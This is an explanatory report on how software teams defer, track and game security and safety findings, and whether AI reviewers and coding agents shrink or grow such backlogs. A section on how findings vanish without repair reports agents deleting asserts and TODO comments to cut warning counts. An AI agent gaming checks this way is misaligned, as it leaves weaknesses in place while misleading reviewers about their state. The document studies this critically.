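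The deadline may not account for all 15 points. Edwards also found that large organisations fix listed flaws faster, and many federal agencies are large. The scans covered about a fifth of the catalogue and only internet-facing systems.

CISA's own figures also suggest that the directive helped. In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, compared with 31% among the local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service. If the agencies' share would have fallen by 31% anyway, the directive cut what would have remained by more than half. However, CISA was judging its own programme, and the two groups may have started from different levels.

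Organisations fixed half of the listed flaws within about 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. But Edwards found almost no difference among flaws of medium severity, so listing seems unlikely to help much with something like the timeout bug.

A deadline also doesn't give anyone more time to do the work. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's annual study of data breaches fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Abbasi (2026) explains in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that the number of instances to fix had grown by 78%, to 527 million. His percentages imply that organisations closed about 59% more instances within 28 days than in 2024. Even so, the number still open at that point rose from about 80 million to 185 million.

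CISA (2026) responded in June with a directive, BOD 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. Agencies answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen possible results, which this table condenses. "Partial" and "total" describe how much control an attacker would gain.

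| System open to the internet? | Attack easy to automate? | Not known to be exploited, partial | Not known to be exploited, total | Exploited, partial | Exploited, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days* |

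*The agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, so there is no set date for fixing those flaws. Similar rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026 for cloud services in the government's approval programme, according to FedRAMP (2026). All the measured effects described above come from the old directive.

The timeout flaw would fall in the top left corner of this table. The harness runs on an internal system and no attacker is exploiting the flaw, so the repair could wait for an upgrade that may never happen. The table suits its purpose, but a team that uses it for safety tooling should change the questions. The team could ask whether the flaw makes a safety result look better than it is, and whether anyone uses that result to decide on a release.

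### Registers, and who is allowed to close an entry

US agencies record known security weaknesses in registers called plans of action and milestones, along with the planned repairs and their dates. A register lets managers see each weakness without opening the code, but only if somebody has entered it.

Some known deficiencies were missing from the Department of Veterans Affairs' plans of action, according to VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). People who weren't independent of the systems had carried out assessments, and the independent group had time for only a small portion of the systems due for review. The auditors closed 6 of the previous year's 23 recommendations, carried over the other 17 (some in modified form), and added 2.

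The department rejected all 19, saying it had already started or finished many of the actions. FedScoop quotes the department as saying it reduced the number of plans more than a year old by 93% in fiscal 2025. Both sides could be right, because a department can clear old entries from a register that was never complete. The 93% figure also doesn't show how many of those weaknesses the department repaired and how many it accepted or closed for another reason.

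It therefore matters who closes an entry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a target date for each recommendation, but its inspector general's office closes the recommendation only "after reviewing and confirming the evidence" (NRC OIG). The equivalent in a software team would be for the reviewer who raised the finding to close the issue after running a test.

Publishing old findings adds some pressure to resolve them. A US law requires every agency to list, in its annual budget request, each public audit recommendation that it has left undone for a year or more. The Department of Health and Human Services' *FY 2025 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* lists 767. It separately lists 26 that were closed without being carried out because the department disagreed or they no longer applied. Few issue trackers distinguish so clearly between findings that are still open and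 those closed without a fix.

The department's inspector general also tracks its recommendations publicly. In September 2026, HHS-OIG's *Recommendations Tracker* listed 3,529 recommendations as carried out and 1,051 as still open, so the department had acted on 77%. These recommendations cover everything from billing to patient safety, and some of the open ones are recent, but the rate is close to Wikimedia's for tasks that followed an outage.

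This kind of register depends on continued audits. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* reports that the inspectors general of 11 Cabinet departments issued fewer audits in the first half of fiscal 2026 than they had averaged from 2020 to 2024. At the Department of Education, the drop was 66%.

A good register of deferred findings is also dangerous if it leaks. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is more valuable to an attacker than the source code, because someone has already found the flaws. Teams often keep such lists in their ordinary issue tracker, under the same access rules as other issues.

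### Accepting a risk until a certain date

Some findings aren't worth fixing now, and a team can reasonably decide to live with them. But Sistany argues that such decisions tend to become permanent. His remedy is for a named person to accept the remaining flaws in writing at each release, with a date for deciding on them again.

Sistany offers no data on whether this raises the fix rate. The obvious risk is that the same manager renews the same acceptance every six months without reading it. A team could make renewal harder by requiring a more senior person to sign the second time. It could also show the number of renewals beside each finding.

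A date alone may also be the wrong trigger. Sistany's example is Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. Evaluators may certify a product that has known, unfixed flaws if they judge that an attack would take more time and expertise than the certificate covers. AI models have greatly reduced the time and expertise attacks require, but certificates come up for review when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks get easier. He recommends recording the assumption behind each judgement so somebody can check it later.

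Suppose the harness team accepted the timeout flaw when only 1% of runs timed out. The reported score could then be too high by at most one percentage point, which may well be tolerable. If timeouts later grew to 20% of runs, the error could reach 20 points. The acceptance should therefore expire on a fixed date or once more than, say, 2% of runs time out, whichever comes first. A program can check the timeout rate after every run.

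### Repair time and automatic closure

These practices get a finding fixed only if someone has time to fix it. Some teams reserve a day a week or a few weeks a year for old problems. No controlled study seems to have measured how this affects deferred findings, but a team can calculate how much time it would need.

In the earlier backlog example, the team has 30 abandoned findings after two years and gains another 1.25 every month. The backlog shrinks only if the team reserves time for more than 1.25 extra repairs a month. Time for one would just slow the growth, time for two would clear the abandoned findings in 40 months, and time for three would clear them in about 17.

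The time set aside for repairs also has to go to the right findings. Developers with a free afternoon will naturally pick something they can finish, and Sistany points out that the expensive flaws left behind often cross several parts of a system. A team could reserve half of that time for the oldest serious finding, even if the repair takes several sessions.

Exempting safety findings from stale bots takes almost no effort. It keeps the finding on the list of open issues, but it doesn't speed up the repair, and it works only if someone has applied the safety label. It would be better for the bot to notify the issue's owner after 60 days without activity, then the owner's manager, and never close the issue. Google Project Zero does something similar by hand. According to its *Reporting Transparency 2025*, the list for 2025 will stay in use until vendors have fixed every flaw on it.

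### What Heartbleed changed at OpenSSL

Sometimes a team goes back to its old problems only after a disaster. On 7 April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers steal passwords and private keys from web servers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that the project then had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations, almost 1,500 open issues, and no policy for handling them.

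The project gained funding and developers within months. By December, it had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, four of them paid to work on it full-time. From July 2014, a core member had to review every change. Commits rose from about 46 a month to about 170.

The larger team found many old flaws. People reported 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL between 2014 and 2016, and only five were in code written after Heartbleed. The developers also returned to Coverity, a static analysis tool they had neglected. Fixes for problems it found appear in OpenSSL's history until January 2009, and then not again until 5 May 2014, four weeks after Heartbleed.

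In the 25 months after Heartbleed, developers also deleted 315 source files in commits that did nothing else. The deleted code included support for obsolete systems and an insecure old protocol. Deleting the files removed any weaknesses in them.

OpenSSL's case shows that a crisis can make a project deal with old code, but it is weaker evidence about deferred findings. The 91 vulnerabilities were new reports, so we can't tell from them what happened to the nearly 1,500 open issues. The project's June 2014 roadmap listed the backlog as a problem and noted that some bug reports had been open for years. Deferral also continued in the reformed project. Charoenwet and colleagues found unfixed concerns in OpenSSL's GitHub pull requests, which the project adopted only after Heartbleed.

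Walden also points out that a low count of reported vulnerabilities is not necessarily a sign of good code. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL averaged four a year, largely because few people were looking for them.

### Evaluators inside AI laboratories

AI companies have recently given outsiders more access to their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

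These terms settle who may publish, but they don't by themselves ensure that anyone will return to last year's findings. The arrangements are too new to have produced later reports. Evaluators could copy a practice from government auditors. The Veterans Affairs audit, for example, has an appendix on the status of the previous year's recommendations, so readers can see which problems have come back. An evaluator's second report on a laboratory could likewise list each earlier finding with its date, its current state and the name of whoever checked the fix.

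Project Zero gives early notice that a finding exists, and when its deadline falls, long before it releases the details. An evaluator could similarly publish the number and ages of open findings, even if the laboratory had redacted the details for confidentiality. Readers would then at least know if a serious weakness had been waiting for a year.

Liu's account of the HAL leaderboard's errors is a small example of public follow-up in AI evaluation. But he was an outsider following up on his own findings, and nobody has a duty to continue the follow-up.

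### How teams game the numbers

Once managers judge a team by its backlog, the team can improve the numbers without fixing anything. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since a developer who closes an old issue may sincerely believe it no longer matters. Each way of doing this tends to distort a particular measure, and most are fairly easy to check for.

| What the team does | What looks better | What would expose it |
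|---|---|---|
| Closes findings without fixing them | Share closed | Re-testing a random sample of closed findings |
| Lowers a finding's severity | Share of serious findings fixed on time | Reporting by the severity recorded at the merge |
| Fixes easy new findings first | Median repair time | Age of the oldest open finding |
| Closes an old issue and opens a copy | Age of the oldest open finding | Counting age from the original merge |
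| Keeps renewing a risk acceptance | Number overdue | Listing accepted findings and their renewals |
| Records fewer findings | Share fixed | Searching merged reviews for unrecorded deferrals |

The median repair time is probably the most misleading of these measures. In the data Abbasi describes, the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, while the share of flaws still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%. Organisations handled flaws as quickly as before once they reached them, but they reached a smaller share of the total. Project Zero's list for 2026 shows the same gap on a small scale, with a median of 42 days for closed reports, while the oldest open ones had been open for 231.

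The age of the oldest open finding is hard to improve by closing easy findings. But one finding that is difficult to resolve can determine the number for years, and people then stop paying attention to the measure. Counting the serious findings that are more than a year old avoids this problem. The count should include findings the team has formally accepted.

Re-testing doesn't require a large sample. If a fifth of a team's closed findings describe weaknesses that are still present, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them about 89% of the time, and a sample of five about 67% of the time. Someone outside the team should choose the sample and test for each weakness rather than read the closed issue, which only records what the developer believed.

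Recording fewer findings is the hardest way to game the numbers to catch. Sistany points out that the ratio of flaws fixed to flaws identified rises whenever an organisation looks for fewer flaws, so he wants every such figure published with the scope of the search. He also argues that a duty to fix known flaws works only if an independent record of them exists, because otherwise the easiest way to comply is to know about fewer flaws. BOD 26-04 meets this condition because agencies' systems automatically report flaws to a dashboard that CISA can see. For many flaws, the deadline is counted from the dashboard entry.

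A software team's review threads already provide a partly independent record of deferred findings. Once a quarter, someone from another team could read 50 merged reviews and look for weaknesses that people agreed to fix later. If they found six and only three were in the register, the register would be missing about half of the team's deferred findings, and the published fix rate would cover only the rest. This check can't find a weakness that a reviewer chose not to mention.

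## Do AI reviewers and coding agents shrink the backlog or add to it?

They do both, and nobody seems to have measured the net effect on a team's backlog. AI reviewers raise many findings, and developers leave more than a quarter of them unresolved. Coding agents write repairs easily, but reviewers reject many of them, and a merged repair can leave the weakness in place. Most of the data on agents' repairs come from 2024 and 2025. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the acceptance rates below may understate how often reviewers accept current agents' repairs.

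### How developers answer an AI reviewer

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* covers 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers left in 341 Python projects. 71% of the threads were marked resolved, ranging from 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex to 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, 93% never got a reply.

Open deferral is rare by comparison. The 25 deferrals mentioned earlier were 5.3% of the 470 discussions the researchers read, and the four promises of a future pull request were 0.9%. If the same rate holds for every unresolved comment that the pull request's author answered, there were about 35 deferrals in the whole dataset. Threads marked resolved may contain more. The researchers don't report checking whether any of the promised work was done.

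The unanswered comments are harder to interpret, because the developer may have seen at once that the AI was wrong or may never have read the comment. When developers did reply, they said 112 times that the code was meant to work that way and 67 times that the suggestion was incorrect. In another 114 of the discussions with replies, they had accepted the comment, usually by changing the code, but hadn't marked the thread resolved. A team that copied every open AI comment into its tracker would add false alarms and finished work to its backlog.

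Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made edit, compared with 64.6% of the rest. The gap was slightly wider for comments about faulty or missing functions, at 74.4% and 61.3%. Human reviewers' suggestions showed the same pattern in OpenStack and Qt, and the same doubt about the cause applies.

### New weaknesses in agent-written changes

Coding agents also write changes of their own, and some of these contain new weaknesses. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related pull requests that agents had opened by August 2025. They ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on the code before and after each change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change added at least one new warning. Working back from the published percentages gives the number for each outcome:

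| Outcome of the pull request | Total | Added a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Maintainers merged changes with new warnings about as readily as changes without them. Some of the warnings must have been false alarms, and reviewers may have judged others harmless. More than a third concerned search patterns that can run extremely slowly on certain inputs, which is a minor problem in many programs. But 13% concerned command injection, which lets an attacker make the program run commands of their choosing.

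Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, studied refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Of 438 agent-written pull requests, 322 merged, and Bandit, a security checker for Python, reported findings in 49 of those. All 49 removed at least one old finding, and only 27 (8% of the merged pull requests) added a new one. Of 2,528 files, 119 had more findings afterwards and 89 had fewer. Most of the new findings were risky coding habits rather than serious vulnerabilities.

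Neither study ran the same tools on comparable human changes, so these figures don't show that agents write less secure code than people. Agents could still add to the backlog through volume alone. If a team merges three times as many changes and defers findings at the same rate, it will have three times as many deferred findings.

*Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 sources on technical debt in AI-assisted programming. It uses "fast-integration debt" for the debt that builds up when people put speed ahead of quality as they merge generated code. Seventy-three of the sources were blogs, industry reports and similar material, and the review found no standard benchmark for measuring such debt, so it is better evidence that programmers are worried about debt than that debt is growing.

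### Can agents clear old findings?

Early attempts to have models fix self-admitted technical debt mostly failed. In *Towards Automatically Addressing Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, Mastropaolo, Di Penta and Bavota (2023) collected 5,039 cases in which developers had removed a comment admitting debt. Their best model fixed 2% to 8% of the test cases, depending on how many attempts it got. Those models are now several generations old, so the result provides almost no evidence of what agents can do today.

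*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that reads a human reviewer's comment and drafts the requested change. In February 2025, Meta gave the system a model trained on 64,000 pairs of comments and fixes. Over the next month, code authors applied the draft for 19.75% of the comments that called for a code change, up from about 11% with GPT-4o a few months earlier. The true share may be a little higher, because the system couldn't recognise drafts that code authors had copied and then reworked.

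The system showed a draft to the author only after the code built and passed the existing tests and style checks, or after a reviewer approved it. Nobody tested whether the draft resolved the reviewer's concern. In a trial on 206 past comments, 99.5% of the drafts passed the automatic checks, but only 68% matched the engineer's actual change. A draft that differs from that change can be just as good, but checks that nearly every draft passes can't do much to separate good drafts from bad ones.

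These drafts arrive during review, so they prevent deferrals rather than clear old ones. Another Meta system works through a queue of tasks. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that an agent proposed nearly 1,600 repairs for broken tests in three months, and engineers accepted and merged 25.5% of them, or about 400. Verification was stronger here because Meta closed a task only after confirming that the failure had disappeared from the shared code. This check was possible because every task began with a failing test, which most deferred findings lack. A team that commits an expected-failure test with each deferral would give an agent the same kind of target.

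For security work in open-source projects, the best figures come from Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*. Of the agent-written security pull requests that maintainers had closed, 61.5% merged, compared with 77.3% of other agent-written pull requests. Most of that gap reflects size:

| Length of description | Security, merged | Other, merged |
|---|---|---|
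| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Three-quarters of the security pull requests were in the group with the longest descriptions. If the other pull requests had the same mix of description lengths, about 66% of them would have merged, and the gap in merge rates would be less than 5 percentage points instead of nearly 16. Description length is a crude measure of size, but the security changes also touched about twice as many files.

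The figures for individual agents are more relevant to backlogs. Copilot was mostly working on problems that someone had already recorded, since 81.2% of its security pull requests were linked to an existing issue. Of its security pull requests, 49.6% were merged. Codex had the highest merge rate, 86.6%, but only 2.4% of its security pull requests were linked to an existing issue, and their short descriptions suggest easier tasks. Copilot's rate is therefore probably the better guide for an agent working through a tracker. Siddiq and colleagues don't report how old the issues were or whether the merged changes fixed them.

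When a repair isn't merged, the weakness stays in the code. Rabbi and colleagues found that maintainers gave no reason for 38.8% of the rejections in their sample, and that inactivity accounted for another 12.3%. So a team can lose a finished repair for a deferred finding the same way it loses old issues.

AI tools also search for vulnerabilities, and every confirmed one adds to the backlog until somebody patches it. Finding out whether reports arrive faster than maintainers fix them would require counting both over the same months, which pull-request data doesn't allow. The jump in Linux kernel fixes to old code suggests that maintainers can sometimes handle a surge of reports, but it doesn't include the reports that remain unfixed.

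### How a finding can vanish without a repair

An agent told to clear warnings can take shortcuts. Almukhtar and colleagues read 100 cases in which agents had removed unusually many warnings and noted how each warning disappeared. The most common operation was deleting code, with 42 instances. In 16 instances the agent deleted an "assert", a line that stops the program if some condition is false. Bandit warns about these lines because Python can be set to skip them. Replacing the assert with a check that always runs is safer, but agents did this only four times.

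In two cases, an agent just deleted a TODO comment. Pylint, a widely used Python checker, counts TODO comments as warnings, so deleting one improves the report. An agent told to tidy up the harness could delete "TODO: handle timeouts" for this reason without changing the scoring. Because the researchers chose cases with the largest reductions, these counts don't show how often agents do this in general.

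AI tools have also begun to resolve review comments on their own. The totals in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* imply that AI agents had marked about 1,600 of the threads resolved. GitHub added automatic comment resolution to Copilot in September 2026, and according to Alenezi, its method for judging whether a comment is resolved isn't public.

### Turning a reviewer's concern into checks

Alenezi proposes treating "resolved" as a claim about one particular version of the code, which needs evidence and can later become false. He illustrates this with a function that reads a quantity from text. A reviewer notices that it accepts "-3", although it should reject zero and all negative numbers. The code then goes through four revisions, and three ways of judging them give different answers:

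| Revision | Commented line changed? | Test with "-3" | Tests with "-3", "0" and "7" | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reformats the code | Resolved | Not resolved | Not resolved | Not resolved |
| The function rejects negatives but accepts zero | Resolved | Resolved | Not resolved | Not resolved |
| A new helper function rejects both | Resolved | Resolved | Resolved | Resolved |
| Someone edits the helper, and zero gets through again | Resolved | Resolved | Not resolved | Not resolved |

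The first method doesn't check what the code does. The second tests only the reviewer's example, so it misses the partial repair. The third adds zero, a neighbouring case, and 7, a valid quantity that the function must still accept. It also catches the last revision, but only because someone reruns the tests after the concern seemed settled.

Alenezi's procedure has four steps:

1. Write several checks from the review comment, including cases that the reviewer didn't mention.
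2. Run them on the revised code, and call the concern resolved only if all of them pass.
3. Record which functions and program-wide values the checks relied on.
4. Run the checks again whenever one of those changes.

If the checks can no longer run, for instance because someone has renamed the function, the status becomes "undetermined" until they can.

To test this, Alenezi built small Python programs with 12 kinds of weakness and put them through 13 scripted sequences of edits. This produced the 441 concerns mentioned earlier and 1,284 later states of the code. A hidden set of six or seven checks per weakness showed that the weakness was still present in 631 of those states.

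| How the concern was judged | Present weaknesses called fixed | Returning weaknesses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Commented line changed | 73% | 5% |
| Reviewer's example, rerun after relevant edits | 37% | 45% |
| Three checks, stopping after the first pass | 30% | 0% |
| Three checks, rerun after relevant edits | 11% | 80% |
| Five checks, rerun after relevant edits | 3% | 97% |

Adding checks helped a great deal, and so did rerunning them. But the test favoured this approach, because the extra checks came from the same hidden set that determined whether a weakness was gone. In a second experiment, an AI agent saw only the review comment and the original code and wrote three checks for each weakness. A separate agent with the same information wrote the tests that determined whether the weakness was gone. The three checks wrongly passed 13% of the weaknesses that were still present and caught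 88% of those that returned. Some errors came from related cases that the checks didn't cover, such as an empty list of values. Others occurred because the two agents understood the comment differently.

These percentages should not be applied to real projects. Alenezi designed the partial repairs to pass the reviewer's example, which partly explains the 37%. The 13% is based on only 12 kinds of weakness, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 26%. Both agents came from the same model family, so they may miss the same problems. The experiments do show convincingly how each shortcut fails.

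For the harness, the reviewer's example would be the ten-run test with two timeouts. A second test could make every run time out and confirm that the harness reports no score instead of 100%. A third could confirm that the repair doesn't change the score for a batch with no timeouts.

Rerunning matters here too. If a constant elsewhere in the program sets the grade for an empty answer, someone could bring the flaw back by changing that constant to "safe", without touching the grading function. In Alenezi's first experiment, a version of the procedure that tracked only functions missed every weakness that returned through such a constant.

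Tracking what each check relies on cut the number of test runs by 34%, but the bookkeeping made the whole process 3.3 times slower because the tests took only millionths of a second. Tracking starts to save time when a single test takes more than about 0.4 milliseconds. A team with a handful of quick tests can skip the tracking and run them all on every change.

The reviewer should read the checks before anyone relies on them. If one agent writes both the repair and the checks, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the faulty repair will pass. Alenezi suggests that an AI assistant draft the checks and the reviewer confirm or edit them, but he hasn't tested how well that works or how much of the reviewer's time it takes.

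### Does cheap repair remove the case for deferring?

Coding agents remove some of the backlog. When an agent drafts a fix during the review, the author has less reason to say the defect isn't worth fixing now. Agents help less when people disagree about the problem or have to wait for another project.

The timeout finding is somewhere in between. An agent could write the new scoring code in minutes, but people would still have to agree on how to report ungraded runs and explain the lower score.

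Easy repair can also make deferral more tempting, since an author may assume that an agent will handle the problem later. In 23 of the 470 discussions in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, developers passed the work back to an AI agent, and all of those threads were still marked unresolved when the researchers collected them. Some of the work may have been done even though the threads stayed unresolved. An agent can't fix a finding later unless somebody has recorded it, so the advice about issues and owners still holds.

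The bigger limit is the time people need to check repairs. In a randomised trial at Meta, showing AI-drafted repairs to reviewers as well as authors made changes spend 5.5% longer in review. Reviewers felt responsible for vetting the drafts as well as the original code. Meta then collapsed the drafts on the reviewer's screen, and a second trial found no significant slowdown. Authors applied the drafts about as often as before. This design suits routine comments, but for a safety finding it leaves the first judgement to the author, who is keen to merge.

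Rejected repairs take reviewers' time too. In the projects that Siddiq and colleagues studied, reviewers accepted 79.2% of human-written security pull requests and 61.5% of agent-written ones. This means they look at about 1.26 human proposals for every one they merge, compared with 1.63 agent proposals, or 29% more. The tasks may differ in difficulty, and a bad proposal can be quick to reject, so this is only a rough guide to the extra work.

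A simple calculation shows when an agent saves time overall. Suppose a repair takes *w* hours to write by hand and *r* hours to review, and reviewers accept a share *p* of the agent's proposals. A repair by hand costs *w* + *r* hours of people's time. If the agent's own running cost is negligible and a rejected proposal takes as long to review as an accepted one, each merged repair from the agent costs *r*/*p* hours. The agent therefore saves time if

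p > r / (w + r)

If a repair takes an engineer three hours to write and a reviewer one hour to check, having an agent write it saves time when reviewers accept more than 25% of its repairs. At 50%, each merged repair takes two hours of staff time instead of four, so the team can clear twice as many findings in the same time. If the repair takes 15 minutes to write and an hour to review, the agent saves time only when reviewers accept more than 80%.

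Agents should therefore help most with repairs that are tedious to write and easy to check. Many safety findings are easy to fix but hard to check. The timeout repair is a few lines long, and most of the effort goes into checking that the new score means what people think it means. A good set of checks reduces *r*, and the team can reuse the checks every time an agent tries again.

The earlier backlog example shows how much would have to change if agents also increased the inflow. That team deferred 2.5 findings a month, never fixed half of them, and had 37 open after two years. Suppose it now merges three times as much code and defers 7.5 a month:

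| What else changes | Open findings after two years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 |
| Average repair wait falls from six months to one | 94 |
| Every finding eventually gets fixed, at the old speed | 44 |
| Both | 7.5 |

As before, faster repair alone barely helps. Agents would shrink this backlog only if the team also sent them the findings it used to abandon and had enough reviewers to check the results.

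Too many proposals could defeat that plan. Rabbi and colleagues found that projects with more open pull requests were less likely to merge an agent's security change, even after allowing for other factors. A team could instead limit its agents to as many repairs a week as its reviewers can properly check, keep each repair small, and start with the oldest serious finding that has a failing test.
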